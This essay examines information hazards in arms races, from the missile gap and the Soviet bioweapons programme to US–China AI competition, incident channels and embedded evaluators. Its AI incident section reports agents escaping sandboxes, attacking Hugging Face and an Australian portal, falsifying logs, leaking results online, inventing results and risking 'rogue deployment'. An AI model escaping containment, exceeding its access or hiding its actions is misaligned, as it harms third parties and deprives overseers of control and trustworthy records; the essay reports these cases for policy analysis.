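In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. It launched the first two satellites soon afterwards. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in missiles, a lead known as the "missile gap". In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA by Parkinson and Potter, found that a CIA paper that June accepted this claim as fact.

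The table compares American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number that analysts later established.

| Date | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Revised estimate, September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

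Khrushchev's boasts were one reason the Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force. Another was that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, which American analysts took to mean that they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and could not be kept fuelled for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and develop a better one. The Americans did not know this. They had noticed that the Soviets were running fewer tests than expected, and concluded in 1959 that the programme was not a crash effort, but their forecasts remained far too high.

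In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 possible Soviet missile launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large Soviet force would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The Air Force replied that the United States was looking in too few places.

How much the absence of evidence means depends on how much of the country has been searched. Suppose a large force would occupy ten sites scattered at random, and spy planes have photographed a tenth of the likely territory. They would miss all ten sites about 35 per cent of the time. An analyst who began with even odds on a large force would still think it 26 per cent likely after finding no sites. If satellites photographed half the territory, they would miss all ten sites about once in a thousand times, and the same analyst would almost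 rule out a large force after finding none.

The United States tried to learn more about Soviet missiles. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August an American satellite returned usable photographs for the first time. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge missile programme when it barely existed. By September American analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be. The new national estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.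 This was probably still too high, but the estimate's forecast for 1963 was right.

The Air Force still disagreed. It thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and expected about 250 by mid-1963. Its estimates had consistently been among the highest. The Army and Navy, which had less to gain from a large American missile force, gave lower estimates that were closer to the truth. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force had also kept its long list of suspected launch sites to itself until the other agencies demanded it.

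If Khrushchev had admitted how few missiles he had, he would have weakened the American case for a rapid build-up. But he would also have revealed that the United States could destroy the whole Soviet ICBM force by hitting a handful of launchers. The truth was therefore an enemy hazard for the Soviet Union, which kept it hidden for about four years. This secrecy encouraged the United States to enlarge its own force.

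The United States did not reverse its build-up when it learned the truth about the missile gap. It had started some missile programmes while it still believed in the gap, so the mistake probably affected their size and timing. But it kept adding missiles for years after learning the truth, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet force grew too, from 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 to between 250 and 350 a year later, according to a later American estimate also published by the State Department. American analysts believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred all along, and Penkovsky had warned that they would eventually have many. Soviet honesty in 1959 might therefore have delayed some American spending, but it would probably not have prevented the race.

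### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years in front of American and foreign reporters. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Four months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities, including plants that could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to do so.

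Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not believe that the American one had ended. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Leitenberg held with scientists from the Soviet programme. All of those from secret laboratories had been to briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were due to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings were much as the army had left them, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial.

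A more thorough visit might not have convinced them. Soviet officials who doubted Nixon could say that the work had moved to universities and companies, and no inspection of an old army site could disprove that. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. If he is right, the Soviet state had the information, but the people who held it may not have passed it on. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to help get money for weapons.

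The United States also gave the Soviets false information. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

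Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, and they have described its effect in different ways. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage suggesting that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The timing allows this, since the false messages arrived before the decision of late 1971.

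In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the deception, and that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme. The papers are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the records of the decision itself remain secret. The interviews are stronger evidence. Zilinskas also leaves the deception out of the six factors he believes led to the decision. Even if the Soviet Union would have broken the treaty anyway, the false reports could have enlarged its work on anthrax.

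The Soviet programme also benefited from true information that Americans had published. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime programme, wrote about spreading germs through the air, which became the main Soviet method. Some Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Rosebury's publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. This is the clearest attention hazard of the three cases, although the evidence for it is memories collected decades later. Declassified American reports provided data as well as ideas, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a design described in them.

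At home, two men had strong reasons to promote the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to bring Soviet biology up to Western standards. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the new programme's most influential advocate. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme, needed to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Reports of a secret American effort would have helped both men, whether or not they believed the reports.

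The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than 40 sites across Russia and Kazakhstan. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Western governments learned much more from a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Soviet papers posted by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers knew about the concealment and discussed it. By then they had seen two decades pass without the American programme reappearing.

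The United States had already publicly given up its biological weapons, so more American openness would probably not have changed the Soviet decision. Soviet honesty could have had worse results. If the United States had learned in the 1970s how large the Soviet programme was, it might have demanded inspections, but it might also have restarted its own. Soviet secrecy made the convention ineffective, but it may also have kept the United States from rearming.

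### What else could have driven the three races

Better information would help most if misjudgement were the main cause of an arms race. Each side should then slow down once its decision-makers learn the truth. In all three cases, some decision-makers learned the truth or probably knew it already, and their side carried on. But they often learned it after spending heavily on the weapons, so the cases are a poor test of what the same information could have done earlier.

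If Fearon's commitment problem drives a race, it should continue even when both sides are well informed. If domestic interests drive it, the armed services and scientists who stand to gain should give the highest estimates of the threat and find new reasons to continue when the old ones fail. If the rivals' aims really conflict, at least one side wants superiority and would refuse a limit even if it could trust the other to keep it.

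| Main cause | Atomic bomb | Missile gap | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Explains why many scientists joined, but not why the project continued | Explains part of the American build-up before late 1961 | Explains what many scientists believed, but probably not their leaders |
| Commitment problem | Plausible if leaders were already thinking of the Soviet Union | Fits, since a small Soviet force could grow quickly | Fits only in part, since the Soviet Union did not seek inspections |
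| Domestic interests | Some role, given the money already spent | Fits the pattern of service estimates | Fits the campaign by Ovchinnikov and Smirnov |
| Conflict of aims | Clear, since the countries were at war | Partly, since Khrushchev was also pressing the West over Berlin | Fits the Soviet wish for a surprise advantage |

The treaty negotiations provide some evidence about the motive for the Soviet biological programme. Britain's draft of the convention included inspections and a ban on research, and the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. A Soviet government that mainly feared secret American work would have had reason to keep the inspections. Fear of exposing other military secrets could also explain why it didn't keep them, and the same fear may have played a part in the protocol talks that failed in 2001. But the programme's secrecy is harder to reconcile with a purely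 defensive motive, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet general staff valued the chance to surprise the United States.

These causes can also reinforce each other. Uncertainty made it easier for people with an interest in the race to argue for it. The Air Force could defend its high estimates only while nobody had photographed most of the Soviet Union, and Smirnov's case was easier to make while few of his colleagues could check what was happening in America. Better information might therefore weaken such people's influence even when it does not change their minds. The satellite photographs did this to some extent in 1961, when most of the other agencies abandoned their high estimates but the Air Force did not.

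### Whether arms races lead to war

None of these races led to a war between the two rivals, although in the first they were already at war. Political scientists have tried to find out how typical that is. Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl (1983), in an article subtitled *A Closer Look*, repeated the study with 86 disputes and found a much weaker link between arms races and war than Wallace had.

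| Study | Disputes during an arms race that ended in war | Other disputes that ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Part of the difference comes from how Wallace and Diehl counted cases. Wallace treated each pair of states in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his examples. Diehl combined such pairs. He also defined an arms race differently, requiring both sides to have raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. His sample had only 12 arms races, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

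Most later researchers found a link between arms races and war, but a weaker one than Wallace's. In his doctoral thesis, *Arms Races and the International System*, Michael Horn (1987) compared the growth of each state's military spending with its usual rate. He found that disputes were more likely to end in war when both sides were arming unusually fast and speeding up. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) compared competing measures of arms races and also concluded that they made war more likely. When she extended the work to smaller states, using disputes from 1816 to 1993, she found that the link held before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons may be one reason for the change.

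All these studies start with disputes, so they miss any arms race that prevented one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, 2005) started with pairs of rival states instead and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (*Just Part of the Game?*, 2011) found the link to war mainly in long-standing rivalries. Long hostility may therefore cause both the arms race and the war, in which case slowing the race would prevent fewer wars than the raw figures suggest.

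Military budgets also reveal little about secret weapons. The Soviet biological programme would hardly show up in these data, and the United States had ended its own. The studies don't record what each state knew about its rival, so they can't show whether better information makes an arms race less likely to end in war. To find out, researchers would need to compare races before and after a sudden improvement in intelligence, like the one satellites brought in 1961.

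## What AI developers and governments tell their rivals

Satellite images could show how many missile silos the Soviet Union had, but no image can show what an AI model can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

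Employees of private companies are usually the first to learn what a new model can do. What a rival state hears therefore depends on what the company discloses and what the company's own government passes on. Five kinds of information matter most: what unreleased models can do, how to make models safe, what has gone wrong, which software flaws the models have found, and the models' weights and training methods.

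### What unreleased models can do

During the missile gap, the US Air Force planned for the worst. A government that knew what its rival's best unreleased AI models could do would not have to do the same, and it would learn sooner if the rival sped up. But it might also discover that the race was close, and in the 2013 model of an AI race, rivals who know they are close take fewer precautions.

Test results can also help a rival improve its own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the techniques evaluators use to find the upper limit of a model's ability can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" is one such technique, and some developers now build it into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone pursuing that ability measure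 their progress.

The public usually learns about a model when its developer releases it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exception from the first half of that year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. In its Frontier Risk Report, published that May, METR concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion by studying released models.

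METR later investigated how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up the company's research. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see in released models alone. When he adds unreleased models, the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Both figures fall within METR's range, so including the unreleased models makes the evidence for faster progress stronger but not conclusive.

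Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow Anthropic's research down. A competitor could use that analysis to decide which obstacles to tackle first. But without it, other readers can't check how long the research is likely to keep accelerating.

A company that wanted to tell a rival how strong its model was might not know. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a person would need. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to test it properly.

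Alarming news about a model can also lead to talks. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. In May 2026 officials said that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. President Trump was about to visit China anyway, so Mythos may not have been the only reason. Still, news of an American advance made talks more likely in this case, a possibility that the static race models leave out.

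### Safety methods

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from preventing accidents. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Methods for making AI safe are hard to separate from methods for making it powerful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working on safety with a rival. The work may advance dangerous AI everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It may expose secrets outside AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

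They apply these risks to four areas of research, and judge the first two in the table more suitable for rivals than the others.

| Area | Could it advance AI or help a rival catch up? | What could it expose? | How could a rival abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Rarely | Details of chips and data-centre security | Hide a backdoor, then fake compliance |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Hardly, since they record what both sides know | Little, if they avoid sensitive subjects | Steer standards to suit its own companies |
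| Shared computers and software | Possibly, since these have many uses | Details of existing national systems | Misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Methods for testing models | Sometimes, by showing how to get more out of a model | Secrets about cyber attacks or weapons | Tamper with models during joint tests |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks, since Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later research. The riskier areas may well also be the more beneficial ones. A shared protocol is safe because it contains little that the rivals don't already know, which also limits how much they can learn from it. Tests for biased or false content are safer to share than tests for cyber attacks, but they do less to reassure a rival that fears an attack. Protocols can still be useful when the problem is coordination, since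 two governments can't report incidents to each other until they agree on what counts as an incident.

Researchers already share a good deal. American and Chinese scientists work together on AI more than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Both countries also took part in an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024.

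Their governments have shared much less, but this may change. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He could have meant general procedures, which fall into one of the safer areas for exchange, or the tests themselves, which fall into one of the harder ones.

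### Incident reports

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and on a more capable, unreleased model. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

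| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Late July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents, and by then the victim had publicly disclosed the attack. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, an American official could have sincerely but wrongly denied American involvement for more than a week. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

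A prompt report would not solve this problem by itself, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The company could offer its records as proof, but these may be unreliable too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Explaining an incident can reveal much more than reporting that it happened. OpenAI's announcement revealed that it had a stronger model in reserve. METR wants companies to go further by logging every serious incident and letting independent researchers investigate the worst. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need to run the models involved and study their training data. A foreign government would learn the most from such an investigation, and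 companies would be least willing to let one conduct it.

Later findings can also change the explanation of an incident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's first account was that agents stole the answers to a test. In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to care more about how the test was scored. A rival that received only the first report would have misunderstood the cause.

The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed another incident involving an unreleased model. OpenAI had told the model to keep its test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A company that wants to keep a secret now has to consider that its models, as well as its staff, might leak it.

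METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. METR had private information from the companies that a foreign government would not have.

Disclosure can be slow even when the victim is a friendly government. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. Australia has little reason to suspect that the US government ordered an American company to attack it. If a Chinese portal were breached, China would have more reason to suspect this, and might see the same delay as an attempt to hide an operation.

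Governments can pass on only what companies tell them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other.

### Software flaws that models find

AI models can search software for flaws that an attacker could use. Rivals often depend on the same software, so both become safer if whoever finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker, who can fix it. But a state that reports a flaw gives up the chance to attack with it. Reporting a flaw also helps attackers if the details spread before users install the fix.

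Suppose A finds a flaw in software that both A and B use. The ability to exploit it is worth 2 points to A, but A loses 5 if B finds it too. If A reports the flaw, both sides repair it and neither gains or loses. Secrecy is worth 2 − 5*q* to A, where *q* is the chance that B finds the same flaw, so A does better to keep the secret if *q* is below 40 per cent and to report it if *q* is higher. Better models on both sides should raise *q*, because separate searches of the same code would be more likely to find the same flaws. The numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning, progress in AI could make some of these secrets less worth keeping.

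The security company Palo Alto Networks had early and unrestricted access to several frontier models, including Mythos. According to The Decoder, the company claims that three weeks of analysis with these models matched a year of testing by people and covered more ground. The models also combined several minor flaws into serious attack paths. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

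One way to share hazardous information is to give defenders a strong model before everyone else gets it. This works only while attackers lack a similar model, and Palo Alto Networks at first expected them to catch up in six months. A rival government with early access could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, but also to find flaws to attack in others' systems.

### Weights and training methods

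A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training methods are less immediately useful, but they can help a rival copy the current model and build its own next one. Sharing weights or methods would do little to prove restraint. It could make a race less attractive by removing the leader's advantage, but few leaders would agree to that, and they could never take the information back.

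Companies have shared some AI research for commercial or scientific reasons. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published "deep residual nets", a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. 01.AI, a Chinese company founded by that laboratory's first director, develops open-source AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government arranged this as part of a bargain with the other. Companies generally try to keep their most advanced methods secret, although theft would still spread them. Transformer raises the possibility that an employee could give the weights of an unreleased model to a foreign government, and describes the companies' security as poor.

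Rivals could still cooperate on protecting model weights, since neither wants terrorists or criminals to steal a powerful model from the other. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for secure hardware and encryption, with each company keeping its own security measures confidential. Countries have already agreed on encryption standards this way. Joint standards would also make it harder for rivals to steal from each other, so a government that relies on spying to keep up may not want them.

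### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, alongside the dialogue described earlier. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. Both governments said the dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits and described a two-way channel for incidents. The White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

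Neither announcement settled how the channel would work. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not said when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching an attack that shuts down a hospital.

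Chinese commentary has raised similar questions. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. The last of these is the hardest to settle when no one can enforce the agreement.

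A deadline would also need a starting point. If a government had to report within two days of the start of an incident, the United States would have missed the deadline in the Hugging Face case before OpenAI knew it was responsible. If the two days began when the company discovered the incident, a company could delay the report without breaking the rule by not looking very hard.

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, led by Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date the two sides had set for the next one, which would meet their deadline. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, described that dialogue as still to come and called for the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release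 a system.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the American and Chinese accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent reported the understanding on military decisions described earlier. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control.

Neither side treated the talks as a reason to stop competing. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, which draws on a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that a continued American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same week. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still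 saw value in talks that help each side understand the risks.

The channel's usefulness will depend partly on how little each report has to contain. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides protected sensitive information. A warning that an agent has escaped, with details of what it is attacking and how to block it, would reveal less than an account of how the developer trained it, and would arrive sooner.

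### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Officials also send rivals a message when they talk publicly about winning the AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race carries dangers separate from those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh renewed the argument in 2025. By then a US government commission had proposed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

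In the stag hunt, talk of a race can make cooperation less likely in two ways. A claim that the rival is already racing makes a side less confident that the rival will hold back, and that confidence may fall below the 2/3 the side needs to hold back itself. A claim that the winner will take everything, such as Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), makes leading alone look more valuable. If both sides come to believe such a claim, the stag hunt may turn into a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence of the rival's restraint could correct the first belief but not the second.

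This talk can be an information hazard only if it is true. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American claims that it is racing are false alarms, like the missile gap, and fall outside Bostrom's definition however much harm they do. If China is in fact racing, the claims are true and may be hazardous, but keeping quiet would also cause problems, because a government that hid the race from its public could not easily explain why it needed safety rules or spent so much on defence.

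There is good evidence that the United States and China are competing. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China is building up its own chip industry. McGuire says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A diplomat who denied any of this would not be believed. In Switzerland in 2024, American officials spoke of shared danger, but their Chinese counterparts suspected them of trying to hold China back, because American export controls were already doing so.

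Countries can compete over chips, customers and military uses without racing to build superintelligence. The word "race" covers both, so evidence of ordinary competition can be mistaken for evidence of a race to superintelligence. It is hard to measure how much the word itself changes policy, because governments that use it usually have other reasons to compete. American officials can easily avoid the confusion by saying that Chinese companies are close behind and that Beijing's longer-term aims are uncertain. This warns the public without telling China that the United States has already decided to race.

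## How to prove a claim without giving away the secret

There are four main ways to prove restraint without exposing the secrets behind it. A state can show its evidence only to a third party, let inspectors see only part of a site, use an instrument that gives only a yes-or-no result, or release information in exchange for the rival's cooperation.

### A third party that can keep a secret

A state that catches a rival cheating may not want to say how it found out. A photograph of a hidden facility shows what the state's satellites can see, and a copied document may expose a spy. Carnegie and Carson argued in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that states often want to reveal violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international body can help if it can analyse the evidence and act on it without sharing it widely.

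Suppose stopping a rival's violation is worth 5 points to A, but A would lose 8 points if its source of evidence were exposed. Publishing the evidence would expose the source, leaving A 3 points worse off. If A can instead give the evidence to a body that has a one in four chance of leaking it, the expected loss falls to 2 points, and A gains 3 points overall by sharing.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Other changes over the same years could explain part of the fall. The agency does need states' intelligence because, as Acton (2014) points out in *International Verification and Intelligence*, inspectors have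 the legitimacy to enter a site, but intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of a secret one.

Confidentiality also makes the third party harder to check. Carnegie and Carson warn that it gives well-informed states subtle influence, which they could use to steer inspectors towards their enemies and away from their friends. The third party may also keep quiet about what it finds. Goldschmidt, who had previously run the IAEA's inspections, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) whether the agency had found South Korea and Egypt in breach of their obligations in 2004 and 2005 and, if so, why it had not reported them to the UN Security Council.

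There can be a reason for such silence. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a treaty, because publicity reveals how common cheating is and makes the cheating look more threatening to other states. This is a norm hazard in Bostrom's sense.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched it.

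Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public about a removal and say whether it was justified.

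OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

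Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired in October also saw the agreements as a retreat. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed.

If each evaluator has the 5 per cent chance of disclosure used earlier, six evaluators would add a 26 per cent risk of a leak. In return, the public gets a judgement that the company did not write. For example, in May METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

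Six people can also miss a great deal. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the material. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that evaluators have no power to stop anything they warn about.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, between two American companies that trust the same evaluator. They seem less likely to work between the United States and China, because Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of an American company, and Washington would have to trust whoever evaluated a Chinese one.

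### Letting inspectors see only part

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in the 1987 INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can check each other. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The inspectors could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not move freely through the factory.

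Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed the X-ray scanner to tell the two apart without opening every container. At missile bases, inspectors could measure neutrons instead. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutrons around a closed container showed which missile was inside.

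These inspections still revealed the pace of production at each plant, and they covered only the places the treaty listed. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, another banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied without telling the United States.

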